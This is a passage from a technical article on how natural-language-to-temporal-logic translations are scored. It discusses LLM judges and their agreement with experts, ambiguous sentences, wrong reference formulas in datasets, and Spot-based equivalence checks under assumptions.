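A better reason is that deciding equivalence is harder in ATL\* than in LTL, taking doubly exponential time in the worst case. An evaluator could still settle some cases with an ordinary LTL checker. Two formulas are equivalent if they give the same agents the same kind of ability and the LTL formulas inside them are equivalent. The checker can therefore confirm that ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ F at_base means the same as ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩ (true U at_base). This shortcut can't prove that two formulas differ, so the remaining cases would need a full check or a judge.

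The judge in this study has instructions to accept reordered conjuncts and clear aliases but reject other logical rewrites, such as true U p for F p, so it does not decide equivalence. In the running example, it should accept output 1 and reject output 2, which replaces until with weak until. The resulting "semantic accuracy" is closer to exact match with sorting and alignment than to an equivalence score.

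Aruta and colleagues tested six judges against two experts, who labelled 599 outputs and initially disagreed on three. After discussion, they agreed on labels for 598. The table gives Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
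| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The sample deliberately included many outputs on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary outputs is probably higher. GPT-5.4 was the best translator in the study but one of the worst judges, mainly because it rejected aliases it was instructed to accept. In 1,167 cases, Llama accepted an output that both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejected. Where the experts had labelled such an output, they agreed with Llama 160 times and with the other two 26 times.

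The judge adds a lot to the score, and the choice of judge matters. This table gives results for three translators. The exact-match figures for the last two are calculated from the shares the paper reports.

| Translator | Exact match | With Llama as judge | Average over six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 21.3% | 69.4% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | about 46% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
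| Fine-tuned Qwen-Coder-7B, with examples | 60–65% | 84.4% | 73.1% |

Using Llama as the judge adds 48 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score but only about 19 to 24 to that of the fine-tuned model, whose outputs look more like the references. GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned model score almost the same under Llama, but the fine-tuned model leads by almost 11 points when scores are averaged over all six judges.

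The expert labels can also be wrong. One sentence required a request to remain pending until someone supplied a missing detail, and made two similar demands. The output swapped the two sides of every "until". All six judges and, at first, one expert rejected it, but the experts finally agreed that it was faithful. It is not faithful by the definition of "until", because "pending until supplied" requires the detail to arrive eventually, while "supplied until pending" is already true if the request is pending at the first step. An equivalence check with aligned names would have caught the error.

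### Several readings of one sentence

A shared vocabulary does not help if the sentence is ambiguous. In *nl2spec* (2023), Cosler, Hahn and colleagues made an early attempt to score what the writer meant. They asked five experts to write sentences that would be hard for a neural translator, along with the formulas they intended. At least 9 of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. An output counted as correct only if it had the meaning the expert intended, even when another reading was reasonable.

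The nl2spec tool shows which part of the formula it derived from each phrase, and the user can correct these parts. With OpenAI's Codex as its language model, it translated 16 sentences correctly at the first attempt and 31 after corrections. Adding four of the test sentences to the prompt as examples raised the first-attempt score to 21. But the tool had failed on three of those four, and they stayed in the test set, so up to three of the five extra successes could have been copied from the prompt.

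One of the ambiguous sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where b holds in the same step as a or the next one. The tool returned G(a → X X b), where b holds exactly two steps later. Many readers would probably choose a third meaning, that b holds at both of the following steps. Readers can't tell from the sentence alone which meaning the expert intended, so a low score on such items is only weak evidence that the translator is poor.

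In Cosler and colleagues' other worked example, the expert's formula and the tool's are equivalent. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ G a and the tool returned a U (b ∨ G a). The paper presents this as an ambiguity that the user has to resolve, but both formulas define weak until, so the tool's first answer already had the intended meaning. People who compare formulas by eye can wrongly treat equivalent formulas as different, as exact match does.

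Different datasets can also resolve the same ambiguity in opposite ways. One nl2spec sentence requires a to hold "somewhere beforehand" if b ever holds. The expert's formula contains ¬b U (a ∧ ¬b), which does not allow a and b to first hold at the same step. Lang2LTL's reference formula for "only after" allows this. Output 5 of the running example follows the nl2spec expert's convention, so whether it counts as an error depends partly on which dataset the evaluator uses.

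An evaluator can score translations of an ambiguous sentence in at least three ways. Suppose the reference formula and output 5 are both acceptable readings of "Go to A, but only after visiting B".

| Rule | Translator returns only the reference | Translator returns only output 5 | Translator returns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the one reference | Correct | Wrong | Not permitted |
| Match any accepted reading | Correct | Correct | Not permitted |
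| Produce all readings | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Requiring one reference suits a dataset whose conventions the translator is supposed to learn, but accepting any reasonable reading is fairer to a translator that is given only the sentence. The evaluator should list the accepted readings before seeing the outputs, because it is easy to justify a formula afterwards.

Requiring a formula for every reading tests whether the translator detects the ambiguity. Aruta and colleagues use this rule for sentences such as "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." One required formula means that each rover has this ability separately, and the other means that the rovers have it as a group. GPT-5.4 with examples scored 88% on sentences with one reading but 68% on those with two. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B fell from 85% to 27%. Only 31 sentences had two readings, so the scores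 on those sentences have a margin of error of about 17 points.

This rule also depends on a correct list of readings. The paper's appendix describes a different ambiguity in the rover sentence, which could mean that each rover can avoid a possibly different area or that all of them can avoid the same one. Neither required formula expresses this distinction, so a translator could find a real ambiguity and still fail.

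Another option is to repair or remove the ambiguous sentences. Saha and colleagues examined four datasets and found sentences such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." A strict reading forbids the robot from visiting AP2 before AP1, while a looser one allows this as long as the robot later goes to AP1 and then to AP2, where it stays. The references consistently follow the looser reading. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict one, arguing that the writer must have included "first" for a reason.

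They removed 60 sentences from two datasets because the strict and loose readings differed. They also rewrote seven sentences in which a word such as "there" could refer to either of two places. Removing sentences reversed the ranking of the systems on SynthNL, a synthetic dataset where they rewrote none.

| System | All sentences | Without ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AdaRule, which learns translation rules from training data | 78.9% | 81.6% |
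| Prompting with five examples | 76.5% | 97.4% |
| NeuroSTAR | 75.8% | 100% |

Judging by the published figures, SynthNL had 95 sentences, and 49 remained after the ambiguous ones were removed. If the systems' outputs on those 49 did not change, AdaRule had matched the reference on 35 of the 46 removed sentences and NeuroSTAR on 23. In that case, AdaRule's lead on the full set came from the ambiguous sentences, where it could learn the dataset's convention from the training data. The people who built NeuroSTAR also decided which sentences were ambiguous, so an independent review of those decisions would make the new ranking more convincing.

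Disagreement between translators can help find ambiguous sentences. When Saha and colleagues ran four model configurations on ConfoNL, a set of short robot instructions, all four formulas were equivalent for 86.7% of the sentences, compared with 25.0% of the much longer sections of the Virginia driving code. Disagreement can also mean that a sentence is just difficult, so someone still has to read it. Distinguishing traces can help someone who knows the intended meaning choose between the readings, as in the work of Mendoza and colleagues.

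### Wrong references

Some reference formulas do not express any reasonable reading of their sentences. Saha and colleagues removed 18 pairs (5.7%) from the four datasets because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces, so they found at most 5.7% of the references to be wrong. Sentences can also be faulty. Andresel and colleagues could not understand one in the nl2spec set even with the reference formula in front of them: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

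First-order datasets have had more thorough audits. *Quizzing the Translation* (2026) reports wrong formulas for 16 of 150 sampled premises (about 11%) from FOLIO, a collection of short stories for testing logical inference. An earlier audit found a similar rate. In MALLS, a dataset generated by GPT-4, some errors in the references come from the instructions given to the human checkers. According to Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, the checkers could use either "for all" or "there exists" when a sentence did not indicate which. "A turtle has a shell and can swim" could therefore be translated as a statement about at least one turtle, although it is more naturally about all turtles.

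Wrong references affect every score that relies on them. Suppose that a share e of the references is wrong, and that a translator is right on a share s of all sentences, regardless of whether the reference is right. If its outputs never match a wrong reference, its measured accuracy is

s(1 − e).

With e at 11%, a perfect translator scores 89%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 71%.

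A translator can also learn the errors if its training data contains them. Suppose it is right on 90% of the sentences with correct references and reproduces every wrong reference. It scores 0.9 × 89% + 11%, or about 91%, which is more than the perfect translator scores, although only 80% of its translations are right. A translator is most likely to learn the errors when the test data repeats the training data. In one of the datasets that Saha and colleagues audited, 76 of the 100 test pairs also occurred in the training set.

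An equivalence check cannot correct for an error in the reference formula, and neither can the other scores. An exact match guarantees only that the output means the same as the reference, which may be wrong. If the reference omits a condition, an entailment test will classify a correct output as too strong. Traces generated from the reference also inherit its errors.

A slightly imprecise formula may do no harm in FOLIO's own test, which checks whether the translated premises of a story lead to the right conclusion. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues point out in the extended version (2025) of their paper that the same imprecision matters more when evaluators score each sentence separately.

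Auditors with limited time can start with the most suspicious references. To find them, *Quizzing the Translation* applied its own metric to the reference formulas, which should get full marks if they are correct, and combined the results with a measure of whether the predicates were the expected ones. In an earlier pool of 368 premises, the auditors confirmed and corrected five transcription errors, such as missing negations and reversed implications. The corrections changed the main result by no more than 0.02. That small change is only weak reassurance, because an error rate of 11% would mean about 40 wrong references in a pool of that size. The method may have missed many of them, or the two audits may have used different standards.

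For LTL, a program can quickly find references that are true of every trace or of none, which is a sign that they may be wrong. Another sign is that several translators return formulas that are equivalent to each other but not to the reference. The translators may share a mistake, so this is a reason to inspect the reference but not to replace it automatically.

### Differences that can never occur

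Two formulas can also differ only on traces that are impossible in the intended setting. Spot allows any combination of propositions to be true at once unless told otherwise. A reply in the Spot mailing list thread *Question on LTL to buechi automata* compares propositions to electric signals, any number of which can be on at the same time. If A and B stand for a robot being in two separate rooms, Spot therefore allows traces in which the robot is in both rooms at once.

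Output 5 of the running example differs from the reference formula only on traces where the first visits to A and B coincide. If A and B can never hold together, no such trace exists, so output 5 is equivalent to the reference.

To check this, the evaluator writes the assumption as a formula, here G ¬(A ∧ B), and adds it to both sides. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent under an assumption E if

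φ ∧ E ≡ ψ ∧ E.

In Spot's Python interface, the check is

```
E = "G !(a & b)"
spot.are_equivalent(f"F a & (!a U b) & {E}",
                    f"F a & (!a U (b & !a)) & {E}")
```

The answer is yes. The command-line option `--exclusive-ap=a,b` adds the same assumption to an input formula. The evaluator must make sure both formulas include it. If only the reference includes it, the check fails, because output 5 still allows A and B to hold together at a later step.

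| Output | Relation to the reference on all traces | If A and B never hold together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| 3 | Strictly weaker | Strictly weaker |
| 4 | Neither weaker nor stronger | No trace satisfies both |
| 5 | Strictly stronger | Equivalent |

The assumption helps output 5, but the other errors remain. Output 4 now looks even worse, because the assumption rules out the only traces it shared with the reference, those on which the two first visits coincided.

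Assumptions can also connect different vocabularies. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that every country located in the EU is an EU country. The reference has separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU, while the output has one predicate, CountryInEU. The score used with MALLS pairs CountryInEU with the predicate for being in the EU and compares the formulas on all eight combinations of truth values. The formulas agree on seven, so the output scores 0.875. In the eighth, something is a "country in the EU" without being a country, which a definition of the combined predicate would rule out. In LTL, if p means that q and r both hold, the evaluator can add G(p ↔ (q ∧ r)) to both formulas before checking them.

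Adding an assumption can raise an equivalence score but never lower it, because formulas that are already equivalent stay equivalent. Assumptions therefore need good reasons. Suppose that on one map the only way into A is through B. Every possible trace that reaches A then visits B first, so F A alone is equivalent to the reference. A translator that ignored "but only after visiting B" would be scored as correct, even though its formula could fail on a map with a second entrance to A.

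An assumption that contradicts the reference is worse still. If E rules out every visit to A, no trace that satisfies E can satisfy the reference or any other formula that requires a visit to A, so all these formulas count as equivalent. Before scoring any outputs, an evaluator should therefore check that some trace satisfies both the assumption and the reference, and that some trace satisfies the assumption but violates the reference.
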